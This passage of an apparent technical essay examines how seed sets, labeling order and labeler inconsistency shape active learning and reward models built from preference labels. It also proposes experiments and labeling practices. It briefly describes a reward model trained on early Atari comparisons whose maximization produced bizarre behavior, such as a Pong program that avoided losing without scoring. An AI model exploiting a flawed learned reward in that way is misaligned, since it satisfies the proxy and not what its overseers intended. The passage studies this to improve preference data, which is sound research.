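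Tomanek, Laws and colleagues (2009) deliberately varied the seed set in *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning*. Their software learned to find names of cancers, which were common, and names of people, which were rare, in a mixture of news and medical text. One type of seed set contained 20 sentences with neither kind of name. In a run that started from such a set and selected single words to be labeled, the software missed people's names until it had more than 4,000 labeled words. When it selected whole sentences, it missed them until it had almost 30,000, although many of those were easy words that came along with the uncertain ones. Meanwhile, it learned to find names of cancers reasonably well.

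Tomanek and colleagues built this mixture so that no sentence contained both kinds of name. In two ordinary collections, the two kinds often shared a sentence, so selecting a whole sentence to ask about one kind also brought in examples of the other, which avoided most of the problem. Similarly, a pair that the software picks because of an uncertain refund answer could happen to include a link.

### How much the seed set changes the final result

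A small seed set can easily miss a rare kind of item. Dligach and Palmer (2011), in *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop*, calculate that ten random examples have a 60% chance of including none from a category that makes up 5% of the data. For 25 verbs, each with one common and one rare meaning, they compared random seed sets with sets of unusual sentences, which contained more of the rare meanings. Active learning progressed faster when it started with the unusual sentences, and it reached 95% accuracy, compared with 94.4% for a model trained on all the labels.

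The difference is small partly because rare meanings hardly affect overall accuracy. The model that used all the labels found only about 7% of the rare meanings, and even the model that started from unusual sentences found only about 13% at its best.

Other results suggest that a small seed set does little harm if labeling continues. *Is More Data Better?* (2022) tested classifiers for abusive language. Starting with 20 labels and adding four selected batches of 50 worked better than starting with 200 labels and stopping. F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and the share of real cases found, was 4 points higher when 10% of the texts were abusive, 10 points higher when 5% were, and 55 points higher when half were. The 55-point gap was perhaps so large because the model with 200 labels had barely learned the task. *Combining Self-labeling with Selective Sampling* (2023) found no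 clear pattern in how the size of the seed set affected uncertainty-based methods, and smaller sets sometimes did better.

The size of the seed set matters less than its content if the set is lopsided. In Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, the seed answers came from people and mostly had high ratings, so balancing the ratings meant discarding more than 80% of the answers. The mix of ratings was more even when an expert model rated the chatbot's own answers. Choosing a diverse set of those answers, rather than a random one, then raised scores on a general-knowledge test by about half a point, provided the number of ratings was well chosen.

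Random selection also did well in Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained language models of up to 7 billion parameters directly on comparisons, with AI judges as labelers. Their active selection rule gave little or no improvement over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per cycle. They suggest that a modern model's answers are varied enough for a random sample to be informative. Active selection did help one fragile model. Under two of the judges, that model lost an average of 10 to 12 points on general benchmarks with random pairs but almost none with selected pairs. They tested only one active rule, so another might do better.

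These studies mostly measure average performance on common cases. With either method, the editor's model could score well on average and still be wrong about every link.

### Comparisons at the start or throughout training

When the learner also produces the items to be labeled, the first labels affect which items are available to label later. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained programs to play Atari video games and control simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People compared one- to two-second clips of a program's behavior, a reward model learned from their choices, and the program practiced to earn a high predicted reward. These steps ran at the same time, so later clips showed whatever the program had learned by then.

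The first clips showed a program that had learned nothing. Comparisons of these clips made up 500 of the 5,500 for each Atari game and 175 of the 700 for each robot. For the games, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on these comparisons before the program began to practice, to reduce the risk of "irreversibly learning a bad policy" (a policy is the program's way of choosing actions).

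Another test used only comparisons from the beginning of training. The labels came from the true game score, so fatigue and changing standards could not affect them. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and maximizing it could lead to bizarre behavior. In Pong, where a player scores by hitting the ball past the opponent's paddle, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept repeating the same long volley.

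An untrained player misses the ball constantly and rarely scores, so the early clips probably showed it losing many points and winning few. Thousands of accurate labels didn't make up for this. If the editor labeled only a new chatbot's first clumsy answers, her reward model might likewise learn to avoid obvious mistakes without learning what makes an answer good.

Continuing to collect comparisons mattered more than choosing them cleverly. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those for which three reward models' predictions differed most, but in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. The labelers' schedules may also have mattered, because contractors worked at uneven rates, which could concentrate their labels on a narrow range of the program's behavior.

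### The loop through the labeler

Selection also changes what the editor reads, which can change her standard. Uncertainty sampling gives her mostly close calls, and a chatbot that keeps improving gives her fewer bad answers. She might then become stricter with borderline answers, like the people who reviewed research proposals in Levari's experiments. Beck and colleagues point out that the labeling order is often chosen to suit the model, and they urge researchers to consider how this affects the labelers.

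This second loop could strengthen or weaken the first. Suppose the editor's early picks favor long answers, and the chatbot learns to always write 300 to 500 words. She may come to see 300 words as short and keep rewarding length. Or she may get tired of long answers and start picking shorter ones, which would correct the model.

None of the experiments described here measured both loops together. In Christiano's test of early labels, the labels came from a game score, which doesn't change with exposure. Levari and colleagues changed the mix of items on a fixed schedule, regardless of participants' answers, and Beck's labelers saw tweets in an order set in advance. To test both loops together, researchers could let some people's answers determine what they label next, give others a random selection, and then ask everyone to judge the same new items.

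### When later labels correct an early mistake

Continued labeling can undo an early mistake, sometimes quickly. Suppose the editor finally sees a link beside a full answer and picks the link. After the model trains on all nine comparisons, its weight on length falls from 0.98 to 0.21, and the probability it gives the full answer falls from 0.95 to 0.81. By the p × (1 - p) measure, the pair is about three times as uncertain as before, so uncertainty sampling is more likely to pick similar pairs. Tomanek and colleagues saw a similar turning point. After the software selected a few people's names by accident, its confidence fell, it selected more of them, and its performance rose steeply.

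But the editor has to be shown such a pair first. If 5% of the available answers are links, about 9.5% of random pairs contain one link and one full answer. If the software chooses one pair in five at random and never picks such a pair otherwise, she will wait about 53 comparisons on average to see one. If training has already cut links to 0.3% of the chatbot's answers, she will wait about 900. She could also look for links herself. *Tradeoffs in sampling and search for early stage interactive text classification*, by Levonian, Lee and colleagues, reports simulations in which letting users search for rare examples gave the classifier a better start without making it worse on new documents.

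The new labels also need enough weight to offset the earlier ones. One new label has a large effect on a model trained on eight labels, but a much smaller effect on a model trained on several hundred that all favor length. In the Atari experiments, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, so the 500 from the untrained program had dropped out by the 3,500th. An editor with a few hundred labels has too few to discard many of them.

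Finally, the editor must still want what she wanted at the start. If months of reading full answers have made a bare link seem rude to her, she will pick the full answer, and her label will confirm the model's original mistake.

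## How to measure whether a small set encodes intent or accident

If the editor's reward model scores full answers higher than links, you can't tell why from the scores alone. She may really want full answers, or the pairs she happened to see may have led her to prefer them or the model to score them higher. To find out, someone has to change the examples or their order and check whether the preference remains.

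### A crossed experiment

Suppose researchers want to know how much the opening examples affect a reward model trained on 20 comparisons. They prepare six sets of 20 pairs and arrange each set in two orders. One order opens with pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly better, and the other opens with pairs in which the longer answer is clearly better. They randomly assign 60 editors, five to each combination of set and order. They then train ten reward models on each editor's labels, changing only the random seed.

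The design is crossed, meaning both orders occur with every set and every seed. Both orders of a set contain the same pairs, so a difference in results between them can't come from the mix of answers. Several people share each order because, if every editor had their own, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the order from the effect of the person. They also couldn't separate it from the effect of the items if everyone saw a set in the same order, as in Beck's tweet study. The software should shuffle the finished labels before training. Otherwise, the order in which the model sees them would change along with the order the labelers saw.

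All 600 models then score the same separating pairs, such as a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one, or a link and a full answer. The researchers can see whether the models differ on these pairs without collecting labels. They need the editors' choices only to find out which models are right.

The design can't fully cross editors with openings. An editor sees a set for the first time only once, so nobody can observe what she would have done with the other opening. Later sessions can show how she differs from other editors, but by then the earlier ones may have shaped her standard. The researchers must therefore measure the effect of the first examples by comparing different people's first sessions.

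No published experiment appears to have randomized the order in which preference labelers see pairs of AI answers and then compared the resulting reward models.

### Dividing up the variance

For each test pair, the researchers can split a model's score gap into parts:

gap = average + labeler + subset + order + seed + interactions + remainder

"Subset" is the set of pairs the editor labeled. An interaction is an effect that depends on a combination, such as an order that influences some editors more than others. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats a label as a measurement that reflects a true value, the item's difficulty, the annotator's lasting tendencies, and variation between occasions. Applying this idea to reward models adds terms for the subset and the seed.

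The subset can matter a lot even if the labeler never makes a mistake. In the earlier example, a regularized model learns weights for accuracy and length. Suppose one pair in ten separates accuracy from length, and an editor who always picks the more accurate answer labels ten random pairs. The gap between the model's scores for a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one then depends only on how many separating pairs she happened to get.

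| Separating pairs among the ten | Share of random sets | Score gap in favor of the accurate answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 19% | 1.04 |
| 3 or more | 7% | 1.29 or more |

The variance of the gap across random sets is 0.20, although the editor wants the same thing every time. The next table combines this variance with invented figures for the other sources.

| Source | Example | Variance |
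|---|---|---|
| Labeler | Some editors care more about accuracy | 0.30 |
| Subset | Some sets contain more separating pairs | 0.20 |
| Order | One opening makes everybody favor length | 0.04 |
| Labeler and order together | The opening affects some editors more | 0.06 |
| Labeler and subset together | A set contains a topic that one editor knows well | 0.08 |
| Seed | Training starts from different random weights | 0.04 |
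| Remainder | An editor clicks on the wrong answer | 0.08 |

The total variance is 0.80, and the labeler accounts for 0.30 of it, or 38%. In classical measurement theory, as Chew and colleagues explain, reliability is the share of variance that comes from the true score. Averaging over many seeds would raise reliability only from 38% to about 39%. If each editor labeled four separate sets of ten in different orders, and the researchers averaged the four models' scores, the variance from sources other than the labeler would shrink to a quarter of its size and reliability would rise to 71%.

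The subset and order terms, with their interactions, measure sampling accident. The labeler term is harder to interpret because it includes the labeler's lasting habits, such as being swayed by a confident tone in every set, as well as what she wants. The overall average combines what all the labelers want with what the base model already favored. Training some models on reversed labels would help separate these, since a preference that remains after the reversal probably didn't come from the labels.

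The result also depends on what researchers count as an error. Chew and colleagues used a data set in which four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, for 500 pairs, and explained each label. Two months later, the same people reviewed the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. When an error meant departing from the consensus, items varied more than annotators, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale. When it meant giving a label that the same annotator later rejected, annotators varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.19 compared with 0.05 for items. The reversal is striking, but four people are too few to measure differences between annotators precisely.

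Studies of classifiers give some evidence on the relative size of these terms for small label sets. *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024) varied several sources of randomness while allowing for interactions between them. Interactions are important because the choice of examples and their order depend on each other, as *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) explains. In fine-tuned models, the choice of which items to label mattered fairly consistently. In models that read examples in a prompt, the choice of examples mattered most, and order made little difference for most models on two-category tasks. Both papers concern the order in which the learner sees examples. Chew and colleagues leave the effects of the labeler's order to future work.

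### How many labels it takes

A simpler experiment would skip the reward models and compare the labels directly. Suppose editors pick the longer answer in 40% of pairs after one opening and in 45% after the other. To detect a difference between two such rates, p1 and p2, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p1 × (1 - p1) + p2 × (1 - p2))/(p1 - p2)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, the usual significance level. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists.

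The formula assumes that labels are independent, but labels from one person tend to be alike. A standard correction, the design effect, multiplies the requirement by

1 + (m - 1) × ρ

where m is the number of labels per person and ρ is the correlation between them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply it to workers who share an employer and working conditions. In groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, a workforce of 1,000 provides about as much information as 48 independent people. The last column of the table assumes 20 labels per editor and a correlation of 0.05, which roughly doubles the requirement.

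| Change in the rate | Labels per group if independent | Labels per group with clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 43% | about 4,200 | about 8,200 |
| 40% to 45% | about 1,500 | about 3,000 |
| 40% to 50% | about 380 | about 750 |

The experiment with 60 editors would yield 600 labels for each type of opening, enough to detect a shift of about eight points, or eleven after accounting for clustering. Training more reward models wouldn't help, because all 600 come from the same 60 sets of labels. The true requirement may be somewhat lower, because both groups label the same pairs, so an analysis can remove differences between pairs.

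With a single set of 50 labels, such a test is nearly useless. Even with 50 labels in each group, the rate would have to rise from 40% to about 67% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A real five-point shift would produce a significant result about 8% of the time, barely more often than no shift would. If the editor split her 50 labels into an early half and a late half, the rate would have to rise from 40% to about 76% for the same chance of detection.

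A shift too small to detect can still change the reward model. A shift of five percentage points would alter two or three of her 50 picks. If one pair in ten separates accuracy from length, her set contains about five such pairs. When all five picks favor accuracy, the regularized model assigns a probability of 0.84 to a short accurate answer being preferred over a long inaccurate one. If two of the five favor length instead, the probability falls to 0.57.

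### Repeats, resampling and ensembles

The editor can't repeat her first session, but there are simpler checks. One is to slip pairs she has already labeled back into her queue without telling her. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. These recommendations conflict in a small set, because 5–8% of 50 pairs is only three or four repeats. Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate. If she makes the same choice on 15 of them, her true consistency rate could plausibly be from 53% to 89%.

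Repeated items reveal drift best when the labeler first saw them early in the queue, as in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. As with Kulesza's nine experts, label changes that go mostly in one direction suggest that her standard has moved.

Some inconsistency is normal when people repeat a labeling task. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of AI responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Choices they had marked "slightly better" were less consistent, so the researchers tested their models only on those marked "much better". In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), 22 people relabeled possible hate speech after at least two weeks. They repeated 74.5% of their labels on average, but individuals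 ranged from 20% to 92%.

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts this much inconsistency even if nobody's standard changes. An editor who picks answer A with a probability of 0.82 will make the same choice twice with a probability of

0.82² + 0.18² = 0.70

A figure like 68% is therefore weak evidence of drift.

A developer can check the labels she already has by resampling them. She draws nine labels at random from her nine, allowing duplicates, trains a new model on them, and repeats this many times. Suppose only the ninth pair separates accuracy from length. About 35% of the draws will leave it out, and models trained on those draws will score a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one equally. The spread between models would show that her apparent preference for accuracy over length depends on a single label.

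However, resampling can't add what the set lacks. If none of her pairs includes a link, no resampled set will either. Resampling also can't undo an order effect, because each label stays as she gave it. Having her label fresh pairs would reveal more but take more of her time.

Training several models on the same labels with different seeds can show what the labels leave undetermined, though agreement between the models proves little. Comparing the models can also sometimes detect bad labels that barely affect accuracy. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on a large public set of comparisons after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some pairs. Swapping 10% of the pairs lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, but a statistical comparison of models from several training runs still detected the damage. The method needs several models or a reference known to be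 clean, and developers usually have neither. When 50% of the pairs were swapped, the labels carried no information, and the correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. A model that has learned nothing from the labeler may therefore default to preferring longer answers.

### Inconsistent ratings in two data sets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for existing repeats in two data sets. In PRISM, people rated chatbot responses. In *PluriHarms* (2026), people in the United States rated how harmful prompts were, without seeing any response. The researchers used software to score how similar two prompts were, with 1 for an exact match. They counted prompts as near-repeats at 0.9 or above in PRISM, and at 0.7 or above in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They called two ratings by one person inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point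 scale.

By this standard, 36% of the near-repeats in PluriHarms (240 of 673) and 20% of those in PRISM (136 of 683) were inconsistent. The PRISM figure is doubtful because an appendix to the paper gives 55% at the same threshold (24,138 of 43,933 pairs). Also, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved the same response. In the rest, the person may simply have liked one response better.

The most convincing cases are 44 pairs in which one person rated the same response to the same prompt, from the same model, at least 15 points apart. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a chatbot answered "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 pairs as non-attitudes, meaning ratings with no preference behind them. They classified 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, four as mistakes such as not reading the response,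 and one as a real but unsettled view.

They acknowledge that this sorting relied on their own judgment. They called a rating a non-attitude largely when they couldn't think of a preference it might express, so unsurprisingly, all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges ended up in that category. A careless click or contrast with another response could also produce such scores. The researchers selected the 44 pairs for being inconsistent, so the pairs don't show how often people contradict themselves.

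The PluriHarms result comes from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three of the pairs made the same request in different words, and people rated the two versions more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. But people rated the first version 15 points higher on average, so some of them may have seen a real difference.

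To find out whether inconsistency affects collective verdicts, the researchers measured each person's consistency by comparing how much their ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much random sets of their ratings varied. They then simulated panels of five. In this analysis, 18.6% of harm verdicts reversed without the less consistent people. The appendix reports 17 reversals when panels came from the more consistent half and 11 when they came from the less consistent half, but doesn't give the total number of prompts.

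Panels drawn from a random half would also reverse some close verdicts, and the paper doesn't report how many. Variation within a theme also isn't always a sign of inconsistency. Someone who gives 10 to a mild question about privacy and 95 to a request for help with stalking may be paying close attention. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering people this way would improve a reward model.

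### A shift that everyone shares

With enough labels, mistakes in different directions tend to cancel out, but a shift that many labelers share does not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply this to stress. They hypothesize that labelers under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort, but they present no direct evidence that this happens to preference labelers, and their numbers are illustrative.

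In their version of the Bradley-Terry formula, the score of an answer depends on the labeler's state, s:

P(A preferred to B in state s) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A, s) - r(B, s))))

Suppose A would win with a probability of P0 under normal conditions. If a fraction f of the labels comes from people in a shifted state, and that state raises A's chance by δ, the overall probability is

(1 - f) × P0 + f × (P0 + δ) = P0 + f × δ

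If a fifth of the labels come from strained labelers, and strain raises the chance that a labeler picks A by 15 percentage points, the overall chance of A being picked rises by three points. For two equally good answers, it goes from 0.50 to 0.53, and a reward model that fits this exactly will score A 0.12 higher.

The number of labels doesn't appear in the formula. With 100 independent labels, random variation of about five points would hide the shift. With 10,000, the variation falls to half a point, and the model learns the shift more accurately. Correlation between labelers makes the shift harder to measure but doesn't change its average size.

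Training a chatbot on these scores can magnify the difference. In the idealized case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyze, a score gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds of A relative to B by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of a penalty for departing from the original chatbot. When λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

The same calculation applies to early examples if s stands for the standard a labeler forms after a given opening. If everyone begins with the same tutorial, they may all shift in the same direction, and hiring more labelers won't correct it. If each person gets a different random order, some openings will favor long answers and others short ones, so the effects should largely cancel in a big pool, but one editor's set has only one opening, so its effect remains.

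### Why consistency is not enough

Hidden repeats can miss a lasting shift, such as the arbitrary but consistent price levels in the pricing experiments. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one labeler may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could repeat every choice perfectly even if the developer wanted them to reward practical advice.

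Evidence of intent has to come from outside the original labels. One source is whether the editor still endorses her picks later. Chew and colleagues estimated from a model that a typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own labels after two months. On ambiguous items, annotators had about nine times higher odds of departing from the consensus but were less likely to reject their own labels. Disagreeing with others therefore doesn't show that a labeler failed to express her own view. But the annotators reviewed each label together with its explanation, and a good explanation may lead someone to approve a label they wouldn't choose again.

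The editor's stated reasons are weaker evidence than they seem, because a fluent reason for a pick isn't necessarily what caused it. Wu had 50 people choose between AI responses and explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected and described it as their choice. People failed to report the swap 91% of the time, and many defended the rejected response. However, some people who didn't report the swap gave explanations that fit their original choice. The page also showed only one response, and the texts were unfamiliar, so an editor who knows her subject might do better.

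The labeler's choices are more informative in cases where the candidate concepts predict different answers, especially if the developer writes down those predictions beforehand. Suppose one reward model has learned accuracy and another length, and the labeler follows her real standard 82% of the time. If she picks the accurate answer over the longer one three times in a row, the evidence favors accuracy by (0.82/0.18)³, or about 95 to 1. This test only distinguishes between concepts the developer has thought of. If she really cares about whether an answer cites the company's policy, and the accurate answers all do, the test will wrongly favor accuracy.

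The setting of the test also affects the labels. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) treats preference labels as survey answers that depend partly on the interface. It also cites evidence that people sometimes override their own judgment when they know their answers will shape a system. A developer could therefore compare the labels with choices the editor makes for another purpose, such as which of the chatbot's drafts to send to customers unchanged.

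To learn whether the opening examples had a lasting effect, researchers could bring back both groups of editors from the crossed experiment. Each editor would review a wide range of answers and then choose between the same separating pairs. If the groups agree this time, the earlier difference was probably an accident that broader experience corrected. If they still disagree and both stand by their choices, the opening examples have affected what the editors want. Researchers could measure the size of that effect, but they couldn't determine from more measurement which group has the right standard.

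## Ways to collect the first labels

Before the editor makes her first pick, she and the developer who prepares her queue can guard against some of these faults, though no single precaution prevents them all.

| Choice | Fault it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read a varied batch before grading | A standard formed around a few early answers | Reading time |
| Practice, then discard the labels | Early mistakes | Labels that train nothing |
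| Grade the first pairs again at the end | A standard that moved along the way | One label per pair |
| Set hard pairs aside in groups | Decisions made too soon | Sorting time |
| Vary the order between labelers | One opening that shifts everybody | Very little, but a lone labeler gains nothing |
| Add separating pairs | Features that happen to go together | Somebody has to suspect the feature |
| Cover every kind of answer | Kinds the labeler never sees | Fewer typical pairs |
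| Ask for reasons | Several rules that fit the same picks | Time, and reasons can be wrong |

### Looking and practicing before grading

An editor can read twenty varied answers before grading any, which uses up no labels. The developers who tested EvalGen changed their criteria when they saw new kinds of output, so an editor who has already seen most kinds should change her criteria less often partway through. This is plausible but untested for preference labels, but students in Elio and Anderson's study sometimes learned better from a narrow first batch.

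How the editor sees the batch may matter too. Amershi describes an experiment where people invented features for a classifier while looking at examples. They came up with better features when they saw visual summaries instead of the raw examples, and looking at whole sets helped only when they also had the summaries. Twenty full-length answers might likewise be more useful to the editor if their length, tone and links were marked, but the markings would also steer her toward the features the developer chose.

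Practice on real pairs takes more labeling. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016), five students each labeled six practice batches of 20 to 30 sentences, or 120 to 180 in total, and settled their disagreements in meetings. That much practice is reasonable before a job of about 800 sentences but impossible when only 60 labels can be collected. Discarding the practice labels keeps early mistakes out of the training data, but practice can still change how strictly the editor judges later pairs, as it did in Wolfe's skin-image experiments.

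Having labelers grade the first pairs again at the end can correct labels as well as reveal drift. The software should hide a labeler's original pick until she has made a new one. If the two differ, it can show her both and ask which she thinks is right.

Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2010) found in *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning* that people naturally revised their earlier input when they could examine several candidate models. To prompt similar corrections, a developer could train two models on the editor's labels and show her the answers they rank differently.

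### Setting hard cases aside

Kulesza and colleagues proposed structured labeling to let labelers postpone decisions. Suppose someone is deciding which pages are about cats. Ordinary software gives her two piles, "cat" and "not cat". With structured labeling, she can also make named groups within each pile, such as "lions" or "cat posters". If she later decides that lions count, she can relabel all those pages at once by moving the group to the "cat" pile. An assisted version suggests a group for each new page and shows her similar pages.

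In a controlled laboratory study, people preferred structured labeling to the ordinary method. They also revised their labels more often and labeled more consistently when using it. Amershi reports that both differences were statistically significant, with p-values below 0.04.

Consistent labels can still be wrong. The editor could group all the answers that only give a link as bad and regret it later, but she could then correct them all in one step. *The Exploratory Labeling Assistant* adds the objection that users of structured labeling can't always tell what the model has learned. For example, the model may not penalize length even if a user has named a group "too long".

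If the editor defers hard pairs and never returns to them, the reward model may keep confusing accuracy with length. A pair is often hard because one answer is more accurate and the other more complete, so the hard pairs tend to be the ones that separate features. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* excluded every comparison that people marked "can't tell". A developer with 60 labels should have the editor revisit the deferred pairs instead.

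Disagreements among labelers can show which cases need a decision. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) addresses the problem that guidelines rarely cover every case, so honest workers interpret the same concept differently. The system uses disagreements among crowd workers to find ambiguous concepts, and groups related items for somebody to label afterward. It produced high-quality labels without detailed guidelines, but cost more than ordinary crowd labeling. Someone who wanted a different boundary for the concept could reuse the groups instead of collecting new data. A version in which workers collaborated was more accurate and cheaper than one in which they didn't.

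Park (2024) tested a later tool, DynamicLabels, in a study with 16 participants. Feedback from crowd workers helped machine-learning practitioners find conflicts and edge cases they might have overlooked in their own label set.

The editor could use this idea by asking three colleagues to judge the same 20 pairs and then deciding the disputed ones herself. This would require 60 judgments from her colleagues, and it would miss any ambiguity that all three resolve the same way, perhaps because they read the same instructions.

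### The order of the pairs

A curriculum orders items from easy to hard, so that people learn the task as they work. Lee, Klie and Gurevych tested this with 40 volunteers in *Annotation Curricula to Implicitly Train Non-Expert Annotators* (2021). For each of 60 tweets about Covid-19, volunteers chose which of six misconceptions the tweet expressed. The researchers made some tweets harder by offering wrong options that resembled the right one. Everyone began with the same ten tweets, then saw the other 50 in one of four orders. The four groups did not differ significantly on the first ten.

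| Order of the 50 tweets | Average total time | Median time per tweet | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,853 seconds | 18.2 seconds | 84.7% |
| Easy to hard, using the difficulty the researchers had built in | 1,060 seconds | 18.0 seconds | 85.6% |
| Easy to hard, using how poorly a language model predicted the text | 1,273 seconds | 18.6 seconds | 83.6% |
| Easy to hard, using a model of each person's speed | 1,324 seconds | 20.7 seconds | 83.6% |

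The best curriculum cut the total time by 43% with no significant change in accuracy (p = 0.72). But the median tweet took about 18 seconds in either order, so the saving came mostly from avoiding very slow answers. When Lee and colleagues applied a limit of 156 seconds per tweet, the averages differed by only 22% (27.3 seconds against 21.2). Their significance tests treat the 500 answers in each group as independent, although they came from ten people.

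People running real projects don't know in advance how difficult each item is. Labeling was still significantly faster with the order based on a language model than with random order, but not with the order based on each person's speed, probably because that method had too little data to learn from.

Medical experts chose the correct answers for these tweets, so the study couldn't detect a change in taste. For the editor, an easy pair has an obvious winner, which is often better in every respect, including accuracy and completeness. A curriculum would therefore begin with pairs in which the more accurate answer is also the longer one, and leave the pairs that separate accuracy from length until last. Ten colleagues who followed the same curriculum would all start with the same kind of pairs.

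A random order for each labeler may be slower to learn from, but it gives different people different openings. Counterbalanced order assigns opposite openings to equal numbers of people. To compare the three methods, suppose one opening raises a labeler's score gap in favor of long answers by 0.3 and the opposite opening lowers it by 0.3. The table shows the typical size of the average shift across labelers for each method.

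| Order | One labeler | Four labelers | 100 labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same curriculum for everyone | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Random for each labeler | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Counterbalanced | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

With random assignment, four labelers split evenly between the two openings only 37.5% of the time. Counterbalancing guarantees an even split, but it cancels only the difference its designer anticipated, and only if both openings have equally strong effects. Random order also spreads out effects nobody anticipated. Neither method removes the shift from a personal model trained on one labeler's picks.

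With several labelers, one compromise is to start everyone on easy pairs but vary what the winners have in common. Half the labelers could begin with pairs where the obvious winner is short, and half with pairs where it is long.

A lone editor can at least order the pairs so that gradual drift in their judgment doesn't affect one kind of pair more than another. If two refund pairs and two password pairs come in the order refund, password, password, refund, both kinds have the same average position, so a steady drift shifts them equally. This ordering won't help if the first pair has a special influence.

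### Choosing pairs that settle something

Separating pairs come in two forms. One sets two features against each other, such as a short accurate answer against a long inaccurate one. The other uses two equally accurate answers that differ only in length.

In the earlier example, eight picks in which accuracy and length went together gave length a weight of 0.98. Adding four pairs that set a short, accurate answer against a long, inaccurate one reduces the weight to 0.24 if the editor picks the accurate answer each time. Adding four pairs that differ only in length instead reduces it to 0.59, if an editor indifferent to length picks the longer answer in two of them. Opposing pairs therefore correct this model more efficiently. But an editor who slightly prefers longer answers would also choose accuracy in most opposing pairs, and pairs that differ only in length would show that preference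 more directly.

Using a few pairs per feature also protects against stray clicks. If the editor follows her real standard 82% of the time, her majority choice across three opposing pairs is right 91% of the time, and across five pairs it is right 96% of the time.

Somebody has to find or write these pairs. If the chatbot rarely writes short, accurate answers, a developer can shorten a long one, but this may remove a detail the customer needed. The editor might then reject the short version because of the missing detail rather than its length.

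Covering every kind of answer guards against features that nobody suspects. Software can sort the chatbot's answers into clusters and draw pairs from each. A developer who already knows about links can deliberately include a pair that compares a link with a full answer. If 9.5% of random pairs make that comparison, as in the earlier example, it would take about 30 random pairs to have a 95% chance of including one.

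Clustering works before there are any labels, but the clusters depend on what the software treats as similar. It may separate answers about refunds from answers about passwords when the editor cares about whether answers are warm or cold.

### Asking for reasons and rules

The editor's own reasons can suggest which separating pairs to write. Lecture slides from the University of Washington outline Flock, a system that turns reasons into features. Crowd workers compare positive and negative examples and explain how they differ. Flock groups their reasons, and the user edits and adds to the list. Workers then label the data for each feature, and a classifier learns from those labels.

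In *Facilitating Knowledge Sharing from Domain Experts to Data Scientists*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2021) propose Ziva, a framework to guide experts in sharing what they know. They note that experts' input is often limited and expensive, and seldom in a form developers can use directly.

A rule is most valuable for rare cases. Suppose the editor never wants the chatbot to promise a refund date, and this matters in one pair in fifty. She would have to label about 50 random pairs on average to see one such case, but she can write the rule in a few seconds.

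The reasons labelers give need checking, however, because many of Wu's participants defended responses they had rejected. Suppose the editor says she chose an answer because it was direct. The developer can show her a direct but curt answer beside a polite but roundabout one. If she picks the polite one, directness was at most part of her reason.

### When training replaces the labeler's standard

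Labelers can also be unsure what they are supposed to judge in a comparison. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested whether training people or rewording the question could change how they turn what they want into choices. Participants learned how a delivery vehicle scored points on a grid, then chose between short paths. In a simple version, the vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for a coin, and gains 50 for reaching the goal.

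People who know this score can still compare paths in different ways. They might add up the points within each path, called its partial return, or consider its regret, which is how much worse it is than the best possible moves.

Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from the goal. Path A goes three moves away from the goal and collects a coin, while path B goes three moves toward it. Path A's partial return is -2 and path B's is -3, so A looks better. But the vehicle is then 13 moves from the goal after A and only seven after B. The best possible totals are

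after A: -2 + 50 - 13 = 35

after B: -3 + 50 - 7 = 40

Path A therefore has a regret of 5, and path B has none. With the same kind of formula as before, someone following partial return picks A 73% of the time, while someone following regret picks it less than 1% of the time. If we train a reward model using the wrong rule, we will misinterpret these choices.

The researchers tried to move people toward each rule, with nine or ten participants per group. The table compares the results with those of groups they did not try to influence.

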